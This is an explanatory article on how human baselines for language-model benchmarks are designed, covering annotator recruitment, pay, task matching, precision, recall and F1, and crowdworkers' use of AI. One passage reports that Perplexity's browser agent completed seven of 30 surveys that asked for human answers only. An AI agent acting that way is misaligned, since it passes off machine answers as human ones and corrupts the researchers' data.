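# Human baselines for language models: how annotator studies are designed, and what precision and recall show that F1 hides

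## What a human baseline is and how it is scored

A human baseline is the score that people get on a task that researchers also give to an AI model, using the same measure for both. Most of these models are language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write and sort documents. Developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same test, because 84 out of 100 could be poor or better than any person could manage. Claims that a model is "human-level" or "superhuman" therefore depend on a baseline, even when nobody has measured one carefully.

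Benchmarks often have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks that test models with questions about images. Fifty-two of the papers reported no human score, and another 28 reported one without the number of participants.

Even when a human score exists, people and models may not have done exactly the same task. SuperGLUE is a set of ten English language-understanding tasks. On six of them, people answered a random 100 items while the models answered the whole test, and in one case the sample was only 3% of the items. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, call such mismatches the most glaring problem with the comparison. That seems a little harsh, because a random sample favours neither side and making the human score less certain is a smaller fault than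 scoring people by a different rule.

### What baselines are for

Researchers often want to know how much room for improvement a test has left, which they call headroom. By 2019 this question was pressing for GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, because the best average score on its nine tasks had risen from 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers (people paid by the job through an online platform), showed them 20 examples of each task, and used the majority answer from five workers for each test item. The people averaged 87.1, so GLUE seemed to have 3.2 points of headroom left. Nearly all of that gap came from one task, a small set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, where people led by 30.8 points. On the other eight tasks, the model and the crowdworkers scored about the same on average.

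*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) includes the human baseline in its scoring formula. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they used and takes the middle person's count as the baseline, for example the third of five. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. At release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level, it describes a typical successful player, and someone picked at random from the ten could well score lower.

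A baseline can also change how readers interpret a model's score. Mercor, the company behind a benchmark of accounting work, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of its tasks, and they averaged about 37%. Without that figure, most readers would take a model's score of 40% for a failure. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that models passed the accountants' average in spring 2025 and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Mercor ran the study on its own benchmark, with four tasks and 12 people, so the exact figure of 37% deserves little weight. These limitations can't as easily explain the gap between 37% and 100%, at least for well-defined tasks of this length.

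The baseline matters more when someone has to decide whether a model may take over work from people. Much of that work is annotation, in which a person (an annotator) labels, marks or answers items. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that nobody has established what score is good enough, such as whether 0.6 is sufficient on a measure like F1 that runs from 0 to 1. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, explain that the score alone cannot answer this because individual annotators also disagree with the majority's answer. A person would therefore fall short of a perfect score too, by an amount that depends on the task.

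Both groups therefore put people through the same comparison as the model. Calderon and colleagues leave out each annotator in turn and check whether that person or the model comes closer to the remaining annotators. Omar and colleagues replace one human answer per item with the model's and check whether disagreement within the panel rises by more than a set limit, 10% by default. Models passed Omar and colleagues' test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35.3%), and in 95 when each model used the prompting technique that suited it best. The outcome depended mostly on the task, so a pass on one kind of annotation is weak evidence about another.

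When a model is meant to help people rather than replace them, the baseline has to include hours and money. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared unaided experts with experts who try a model first, check its output, and do the job themselves if the output is not good enough. Trying a model first promised to save time and money with the models of 2025, although even the best one matched or beat the expert's work in only 47.6% of comparisons. A model below the human baseline may therefore still be worth using, provided that checking its work takes little time and money.

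### Label makers, test takers and judges

People do three jobs in evaluations that are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call all of these people annotators. Some make the reference labels, the answers that count as correct (also called gold labels). Others take the test, and researchers score their answers against those labels just as they score the model's. The human baseline comes only from this second group. Still others judge what a model has produced, for instance by picking the better of two reports.

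A benchmark's labels are human answers, but other people may disagree with them, so they don't establish a human baseline of 100%. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, checked this on nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning. They put 30 items from each to 117 people, who agreed with the published labels 69.7% of the time on average. On one task, telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, where guessing would give 50%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because people from the same pool reached 88% on a set of simple ethical questions. Some of it may be due to participants answering with sliders instead of picking an option. Still, a model with a perfect score on the supportiveness task would give answers that many people disagree with.

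Judges of model output measure the model, and they produce a human score only if they also judge human work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of how researchers have people evaluate long generated texts, makes the same distinction in its coding rules, which exclude benchmarks where people only supply labels.

GDPval, for example, used different experts to produce the human baseline and to grade it. The first group, who had 14 years' experience on average, wrote the tasks and completed them, and their work is the baseline. Other experts from the same occupation then ranked human and model work without being told which was which, though stylistic habits sometimes revealed which work was a model's. Having written the tasks probably gave the first group an advantage over the models.

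*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people should find easy, was stricter on this point. Four people attempted each candidate question, none of them its author or an earlier reviewer, and an independent reviewer graded their answers. Across 315 candidate questions, 80.3% of their answers were correct. The designers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and further selection left 136. The same people's answers to those questions were 90.8% correct. Some of the rise presumably came from removing ambiguous questions, but the filter itself also raised the score. Because every remaining question had at least three right answers out of four, the human score could not be below 75%. Testing a new group of people on the 136 questions would show how much of the rise remains without this selection effect.

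In SQuAD 1.1, a reading test from 2016, the same pool of crowdworkers supplied both the human predictions and the labels. At least three workers answered each question by selecting a stretch of text. The researchers scored one worker's answer as the human prediction and used the others' answers as the labels. Declerck and colleagues think this probably understates human ability. This is plausible because workers were advised to finish five questions in two minutes, and the worker being scored lost points whenever the others, who were equally hurried, had selected something else.

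### Hits, misses and false alarms

Many baselines are just the percentage of right answers. That is too coarse when the task is to find something, such as mistakes in a text or messages that break a rule. For example, suppose a proofreader checks ten sentences, four of which contain an error according to the reference labels. The proofreader flags three sentences, two of which contain an error. Each sentence falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains an error and whether the proofreader flagged it.

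| | Contains an error (4) | Contains no error (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader flags it | 2 true positives | 1 false positive |
| Proofreader leaves it | 2 false negatives | 5 true negatives |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. Suppose a language model flags seven of the same ten sentences, including all four that contain an error. It has 4 true positives (TP), 3 false positives (FP), no false negatives (FN) and 3 true negatives (TN). The usual measures are as follows.

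| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Proofreader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items handled correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | share of items that should be flagged that were flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
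| Specificity | share of items that should not be flagged that were left alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 4/7 = 0.57 | 8/11 = 0.73 |

The proofreader and the model have the same accuracy, but the proofreader missed half of the errors, and the model flagged half of the correct sentences. An editor who must keep every mistake out of print would want the model's list, while one who has to check every flag by hand might not. The model has the higher F1, but F1 is calculated without true negatives, so anyone who flagged all ten sentences would score 0.57, the same as the proofreader.

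Accuracy becomes a worse guide when the thing to find is rare (has low prevalence). *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 83 are safety violations. One classifier missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms; another missed 36 and raised 69. The second has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, although it missed more violations. A classifier that flagged nothing would score higher than both, at 91.7%. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers who measure people for comparison with algorithms to report the patterns of false positives and false negatives as well as the main score.

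All of these measures treat the reference labels as correct. If the people who made the labels missed an error, an annotator or model that finds it gets a false positive. The measures also differ from inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely independent annotators' labels match, because two annotators can agree and both be wrong.

### The choices behind the number

A human baseline can change with the viewing conditions even when the questions stay the same. Kang and colleagues had people answer 960 questions about images under several conditions. Online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Using the same model answers in both comparisons, 13 of 20 models scored above the first baseline and six scored above the second.

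Viewing time is one of many details that somebody has to settle. The larger choices come roughly in the following order.

1. Which people take the test. On GLUE's task of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 66.4, where an earlier panel of linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3.
2. What instructions, training and working conditions they get. For GLUE's task of spotting duplicate questions, the crowdworkers saw 20 examples and a short set of instructions, while the models trained on 364,000 examples and finished more than 12 F1 points ahead. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write brief instructions that matched the labels.
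3. Which reference labels count as correct. With the labels that Ying and colleagues examined, ordinary participants look incompetent at recognising support.
4. How several people's answers become one score. For one SuperGLUE task, on word meanings, the researchers averaged the scores of individual annotators. For most of the others they took a majority vote, the label that most annotators of an item chose. The "human" in that benchmark is sometimes a typical person and sometimes a committee.
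5. Which measure to report. The proofreader above ties with the model on accuracy, wins on precision and loses on F1.

Readers can judge a baseline only if the researchers disclose these choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in AI model reports, calls for developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and the resources they could use. Under the standard, developers must justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) adds controls for attention, bias and fatigue, which matter more for people than for models.

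## Recruiting and screening the annotators

Researchers measure a human baseline on a small number of people, but readers take it to describe a larger group, such as adults in general or practising accountants. Which group it can describe depends on whom the researchers recruited and screened out. The same model can score far above one group and well below another, so a claim of human-level performance is incomplete without a description of the people tested.

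### Whom the baseline stands for

Researchers usually draw on one of four groups. Suppose that a model looks for unfair clauses in rental contracts.

| Group | In this example | Claim that a win over this group supports |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained laypeople | Tenants who get a contract and a question | The model finds more than tenants find by themselves |
| Trained non-experts | Crowdworkers who first practise on contracts with known answers | The model does better than people whom a company could hire and train in a day |
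| Domain experts | Lawyers who handle tenancy disputes | The model works at a professional standard on this task |
| Best available expert | The highest-scoring of several such lawyers | The model beats the strongest person who took part |

Laypeople are the right comparison when a model has to predict how ordinary people react. A professional taster might describe food better than the average shopper but be worse at predicting which products that shopper prefers. *TasteBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how food products compare in sensory tests with untrained consumers. It scored each of 627 consumers on how often their own ratings put two products in the same order as the average of the other panelists. The median consumer matched that order for 65.0% of pairs, and the best model for 66.1%. The consumers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.077, where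 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), so their low score probably reflects different tastes more than a lack of skill.

Trained non-experts suit tasks that most educated people can do once they understand the question. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) chose tasks of this kind and excluded material such as medical notes. A doctor has no advantage in deciding what a pronoun refers to, so hiring one would add cost without strengthening the baseline. Practice helps because it removes misunderstandings about what counts as a correct answer. Trained non-experts also do much of the world's annotation work, so they are the natural comparison when a company wants a model to take over that work.

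Both of these groups set too low a bar for work that takes years to learn. A model that reads contracts better than tenants do may still read them worse than a lawyer would. Experts are also the people whose work the model would replace or support. But "expert" covers a wide range of ability. Mercor's junior accountants were professionals who averaged 37%, and experienced partners might well have scored higher.

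A claim that a model is "superhuman" calls for a comparison with the best people available. Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers often estimate a vague "human baseline" instead, while other parts of AI have met this standard. IBM's Deep Blue played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson played the quiz champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Chess has ratings and quiz shows have champions, but most language tasks have no such ranking. "The best" then means the best of those who tried, and how good that person is depends on how many people tried. If researchers pick *n* people at random from a profession, the chance that at least one belongs to its top tenth is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three people and 65% for ten.

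### Filters, tests and pay

Many baselines come from crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where researchers can restrict who takes part. They commonly filter workers by country, age and language. They often also require a minimum approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past jobs that the clients accepted. One SuperGLUE task, ReCoRD, asks readers to fill in a missing name in a question about a news article. Its workers had to live in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom and to have done at least 50 earlier jobs, with 95% accepted.

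An annotator's approval rate is easy to check but is weak evidence of good work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) required a rate above 98% on both platforms, plus at least 100 approved jobs on Mechanical Turk. Most of the Mechanical Turk workers who passed these filters still appeared to be using AI to write their answers. One reason may be that researchers rarely reject work. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use, and if most other researchers do the same, bad work doesn't lower a worker's approval rate.

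A qualification task gives better evidence because it tests people on the work they will do. Wang and colleagues used one for six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and took published human scores for the other four.

1. Workers read short instructions, with a link to a page of frequently asked questions, and practised on up to 30 examples. After answering each one they could reveal the correct label.
2. Workers who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median of all trainees qualified for the main job.
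3. Five qualified workers answered each of 100 randomly chosen test items, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. For one task, a set of 146 pronoun puzzles, they answered every item, although Declerck and colleagues list it among the samples of 100.
4. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour in both phases, according to TurkerView, a site where workers review jobs.

A median cutoff admits roughly the better half of the workers who tried, however good or poor they are. A fixed cutoff, such as the 65% that Nangia and Bowman required for one of the other tasks, would admit nobody if every worker scored below it. Five examples are also too few to reliably screen out guessing. If the median is 80% on a yes-or-no task, someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but less than a 0.1% chance of getting at least 24 out of 30. The practice page also showed the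 correct label before the worker pressed submit, so passing was even easier if workers could still change their answers at that point.

Even so, the procedure probably made the human score higher than a typical crowdworker's, since it combined the answers of people who had done comparatively well during practice. Discarding weak annotators after the main job can also raise a score, but then the researchers are using the same answers to choose the annotators and to calculate the score they report.

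The workers' ability also affected which tasks entered the benchmark. Wang and colleagues dropped several candidates because BERT, a language model from 2018, beat the crowdworkers or came close. On one, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%. Wang and colleagues call these baselines "admittedly conservative", and found it hard to train workers well for some of the rejected tasks. When SuperGLUE appeared, people scored almost 20 points higher on average than the best model its creators had trained. Some of that lead came from removing the tasks on which people did badly.

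Pay varied more than any other part of recruitment. In their 2023 audit of SuperGLUE and the SQuAD reading tests, Declerck and colleagues found rates from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the tasks above. The two SQuAD tests paid $9 and $10.50, and the rate for MultiRC, another reading task, was unknown. Researchers also often left out the number of annotators and their backgrounds, which makes it hard to tell whose performance the scores measure.

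The scores don't clearly support Declerck and colleagues' plausible suspicion that low pay lowered annotators' performance. Workers on ReCoRD scored 91.7 at $3.60 an hour, while workers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, scored 89.0 at $23.75. The tasks differ in difficulty, so only an experiment that varied the pay for a single task could settle the question. Their suggestion that pay might explain an 18.2% error rate on MultiRC is even weaker, because the pay for that task is unknown and the 18.2 is 100 minus an F1 score, which isn't an error rate.

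With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between paying annotators more, hiring more of them and covering more items. Coverage was often low in SuperGLUE. Besides the 3% sample for BoolQ, people answered 21.4% of the test items for the task on word meanings and 16.6% for a task on whether one sentence follows from another. "Five workers per item" also doesn't specify how many people took part, because the 500 answers for a task could come from anywhere from five to 500 workers. If only five people take part, one person who misreads the instructions affects a fifth of the data.

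Once the work begins, researchers check for carelessness by inserting attention checks (very easy questions that only an inattentive person gets wrong) and comprehension questions, and by looking for people who finish suspiciously fast. These checks date from a time when workers who wanted to save effort could do little but click at random. Workers can now use a language model instead, which passes most of the checks.

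### When crowdworkers use AI

Most crowdworkers are paid by the task, which gives them a reason to let a language model do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier summarization job on Mechanical Turk. Using keystroke records and a classifier that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The figure may not hold for other tasks, since summarizing is a typical job to give a model.

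Xu and Malkin's newer estimate of AI use varied widely by platform. In July and August 2025, they ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted something at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

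Four people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%, and the method misses anyone who retypes an AI answer. The data are also more than a year old, so today's rate on Prolific may well be higher. These limitations don't explain the tenfold difference between the platforms. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which suggests that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were not independent people.

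In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

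AI use contaminates a baseline because the human score then partly measures a model. Let *h* be people's true accuracy, *m* the accuracy of the model they use, and *f* the share of answers that come from it. The measured baseline is

(1 − *f*)*h* + *fm*.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the annotators' answers come from a language model that is as accurate as the model under test. If people working alone would score *h* and the model scores *m*, the model's measured lead shrinks from *m* − *h* to (1 − *f*)(*m* − *h*). For example, if people would get 70% right, the model gets 90%, and 30% of the answers come from a model, the measured human baseline is 76% and the model's lead is 14 points instead of 20. When people are better than the model, their measured lead shrinks by the same proportion.

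A majority vote protects the baseline only when AI use is rare. Suppose five workers label each item and decide independently whether to use AI. If 8% of workers use it, at least three of the five will do so on about one item in 200. If 84% use it, this happens on about 97% of items, and the majority answer usually comes from a model. AI use can also make the annotators look more reliable than they are, because similar answers raise inter-annotator agreement. In Xu and Malkin's data, the suspected AI answers were more alike than the other answers.

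The formula assumes that workers pass on the model's answers faithfully, but they may not. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly. Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that these people used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, AI use on a labelling task could just as easily lower a baseline. It would also be harder to detect, because workers who click labels don't need to paste any text.

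Efforts to stop annotators from using AI have had mixed results. Asking them not to use it takes the least effort. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated AI use at about 30% on a summarization task, and found that such requests, combined with measures that make AI harder to use, cut it by roughly half. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none in 50, though a drop this small could be due to chance.

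Blocking copy and paste worked less well. Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk and estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Keystroke data was missing from 13.7% of responses, apparently because people had disabled the page's tracking code, and 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On this platform the block mostly replaced AI answers with bad human ones, though it might work better on a platform with more conscientious workers.

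Detecting AI use after annotators have answered also has problems. Among the 44 researchers who had seen AI answers, 63.6% told Velutharambath and colleagues that unusually fast completion was a sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the other participants, although this difference could be due to chance. Open questions with no right answer were better at identifying suspected AI users. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants. These questions will stop working once people or models learn to avoid the typical answers.

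AI agents that operate a web browser can fill in a whole survey on their own. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude agent completed many of the ordinary surveys but refused all 30 that asked for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. An explicit request therefore deterred some agents, as well as some people. Its effect on agents depended on how their developers had trained them, and newer agents or more determined users could behave differently.

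How researchers handle suspicious answers also affects the baseline. Twenty-five of the 44 had excluded them, but six had kept at least some without any special treatment.

### What researchers disclose about annotators

Documentation has improved since the benchmarks that Declerck and colleagues audited, though mostly in the details that are easiest to state. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main language-processing conferences and one journal. They found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation". Because one paper can contain several studies, they counted annotation tasks and found 2,667. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details of each task.

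Over the whole period, papers reported how researchers recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, the annotators' expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. They reported language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%, and they released the annotation guidelines for 34.1%. The expertise figure is generous because it includes tasks that the coding scheme treated as needing no special skill. By the counts in the paper's appendix, researchers specified a definite level of expertise for only about 47% of tasks.

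Most rates rose between the first and second half of the period.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Exact rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Annotation guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
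| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |

In the same counts, the share of tasks with reported screening rose from about half to nearly two thirds among those that used any crowdworkers. Screening of crowdworkers still fell from 24.3% to 17.9% of all tasks, because crowdsourcing itself fell from 46.7% to 25.0%.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for authors to report details about their data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear sign that it improved reporting, which was already getting better before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards. Careful researchers may already have been doing what the checklist covers, and there was no comparison group to show how reporting would have changed without it.

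These percentages are approximate. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, Gemini's entries matched the agreed answer 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other (79.2%). Differences of a few points mean little, but the rise in reporting of pay is probably too large to be explained by coding errors. The search terms also favour papers that mention their annotation work in the title or abstract, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting in other papers may be worse. Some annotators received no training, so a missing entry doesn't always mean poor reporting.

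Only about a tenth of the tasks aimed to measure human performance. Papers described quality control and recruitment for these tasks more often than for studies in which people judge model output, but less often than for new datasets. Readers of a paper with a human baseline still often can't tell whether the annotators had any training or how well they knew the language.

### Hiring experts

As crowdsourcing declined, the share of tasks that used highly expert annotators rose from 19.2% to 37.2%.

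*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. The researchers chose 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management by screening CVs and interviewing each candidate. The experts wrote the questions from cases they knew and graded the models' answers. They received a monthly stipend based on the pay of early-career professionals in their country. That is modest for a test of executive judgment and may have limited how senior the experts were.

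The human answers solved 92.4% of questions, compared with 56.9% for the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5. But the human baseline covers only 33 of the 413 questions, answered by the people who wrote them. The question writers drew up checklists of five to ten points that a good answer should include, and an answer had to meet at least 60% of these points to count as solving the question. They also rewrote their questions, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the checklist.

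The separate scores suggest that all this helped the experts a lot. On the checklist, human answers scored 94.9% and Fable 5's scored 61.9%. On a general five-point scale for qualities such as reasoning and clarity, the gap was only 4.33 to 4.14. The choice of the 33 questions probably doesn't explain this, since Fable 5's score on that scale was almost the same on 32 questions with human answers. Graders who didn't know which answer was human still ranked it first 74% of the time, so the experts' advantage is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because nobody asked the experts to answer one another's questions.

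Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided this problem in *TasteVal* by recruiting people specifically to take the test. The benchmark measures how well a person or model chooses experiments in AI research, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. The 24 experts had research experience related to their task and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4–16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the baseline reflects experts working without a tool that many of them probably use every day.

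At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline but averaged six attempts per task for each model, which gives the humans an advantage. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computation than the experts needed. This supports the claim that it beats a strong specialist on such tasks. It is weaker evidence about the best researchers in the field, because the 24 people averaged only three per task.

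Baselines like these are expensive mainly because they take many hours. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour. That rate is about five times what SuperGLUE's crowdworkers earned, but an attempt could take up to about 75 paid hours. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and Jaffe and Sherburn think models might do considerably better with a budget as large as the experts'.

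Most of the expense in EuroExec went into grading. One evaluator needed about five hours to assess six models' answers to a single question, and two evaluators assessed every answer, which accounts for the more than 4,000 hours Arnal and colleagues report. Writing and grading human answers to all 413 questions would have added to that total. For long, open-ended work, hiring people to take the test is therefore only part of the cost, because other experts must grade their answers.

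## Instructions, training and working conditions

Even well-chosen annotators do badly if they misunderstand the task. A model can fail for the same reason, so a fair comparison requires preparing both. Researchers have often prepared one much better than the other, and in several studies the result changed once someone corrected the imbalance.

### What counts as the same task

Asking people and a model the same questions isn't enough, because at least six other conditions can affect their scores.

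| Condition | What people may get | What a model may get |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Written rules for deciding each case | The same rules in its prompt, the text it receives with the question |
| Examples | Practice items with answers | Solved items in the prompt, or thousands of them in training |
| Context | The document or image that the question is about | The same material, perhaps in a different form |
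| Tools | Web search, a calculator, notes | Web search, a program that runs code |
| Time | Minutes per item, or a deadline | A limit on how much text it writes while working out an answer |
| Answer format | Buttons, a slider or an empty box | A list of options or free text |

The answer format alone can produce a large gap between people and models. Kang and colleagues offered two answers to every question in their main experiment on questions about images. They then gave 192 of the questions to new participants with the original two to five options. People's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, and the models' by 18 to 26, largely because guessing works less often when there are more options. A study that gave people two options and the model four could therefore show a human lead of this size even if both were equally good.

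Viewing conditions are harder to match. The same study used V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images. Its creators reported a human score of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% under the best of four viewing conditions. Guessing between two options would have given them 50%. They saw each image at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to make out. The models received a digital file, which has no such limit. The participants would probably have done much better if they had been able to zoom in.

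People and models should get the same source material, answer options and scoring rule, because changing any of these for one side changes the task. Practice and page layout can differ, since they only help participants understand what to do. People may also need a break every hour, and a model may need to be told to reply with a single letter.

The time annotators are given has no exact equivalent for a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a model can fail a problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it when allowed to write out more intermediate steps. They compare this to a student who can't do a sum mentally but can with pen and paper. A sensible rule is to give annotators the time, and models the intermediate steps, that they would have in real use, and to report both amounts.

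When researchers change the instructions for either people or models, they should change them for both. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five models wrote stories about sequences of film images. With short instructions, people averaged 0.50 on a measure of coherence and the best models 0.45. The researchers then wrote longer instructions and collected new stories from both people and models. People averaged 0.48 and the best model 0.46. If the researchers had reused the old human stories, the gap would have been 0.04 instead of 0.02, though all these differences are small.

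Annotators given the same instructions can still be unequally prepared. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts in which people appeal to moral values to support a demand, human annotators judged 150 passages using the same detailed prompts as the models. Experts who already knew the project agreed with one another more than the other annotators or the models did, probably because they had learned things about the definitions that the prompts didn't contain.

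### Twenty examples against 364,000

Before 2019, the available human scores for GLUE's tasks came from studies with different methods. Nangia and Bowman used one procedure for all nine tasks.

1. Workers read a short page that described the job, explained the labels and gave at least one example. A page of frequently asked questions told them whether the labels were balanced.
2. They practised on the 20 examples, five to a page, and could reveal the correct answers, as in SuperGLUE.
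3. Because workers could still change their answers afterwards, Nangia and Bowman kept the pass mark low, at 65%.
4. Five workers labelled each of 500 random test items per task, or 145 for the small set of pronoun puzzles.

People beat BERT on six of the nine tasks. They did worst against BERT on the duplicate-question task, which uses pairs of questions from Quora. Their F1 was 59.5, and BERT's was 72.1.

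The labels for this task are hard to predict. In one pair, both questions ask about affordable resorts in Goa, but only one specifies safe resorts by the beach. They are labeled as duplicates. In another pair, both questions ask where Indian students can get a free education, but only one is limited to Europe. These are labeled as different questions. Nangia and Bowman didn't have the instructions behind the original labels and couldn't work out a simple rule from the data.

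The researchers ran two checks to find out why people had done so badly. In one, they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed. In the other, they trained BERT on far fewer examples.

| Quora question pairs | People's F1 | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full preparation (20 examples for people, 364,000 for BERT) | 59.5 | 72.1 |
| Same, but only items with a unanimous human vote | 74.1 | 78.0 |
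| BERT trained on 5,000 examples | – | 61.0 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 examples | – | 55.8 |
| BERT trained on 500 examples | – | 51.2 |

On the unanimous items, BERT's lead over people shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9. Nangia and Bowman reason that workers disagree either because an item is difficult or because the guidelines don't cover it. BERT had learned the labelling habits from its training data, so only difficulty should lower its score. Since people gained much more than BERT without the disputed items, unclear guidelines had probably lowered their scores. People also gained on BERT in GLUE's other paraphrase task, going from 3.0 F1 points behind to 0.9 ahead.

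This check is weaker than it looks because it selects items by how people answered them. If five people disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. Dropping these items therefore removes many human mistakes, whether bad guidelines or tiredness caused them, but removes BERT's mistakes only when they fall on the same items. The odd labels in the Goa and Europe examples are more direct evidence that the instructions caused mistakes.

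In the second check, BERT scored below the people when trained on 1,000 examples and slightly above them when trained on 5,000. Even 500 examples are 25 times as many as the workers saw, although the workers had a lifetime of experience with English. That experience was a large advantage in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with a more familiar rule, on which people scored 92.0 and BERT with 500 examples scored 61.8. BERT's lead on the Quora pairs therefore probably comes more from learning how that dataset was labelled than from understanding questions better. Giving the workers several hundred solved pairs would have tested this, and Nangia and Bowman expected more training to help.

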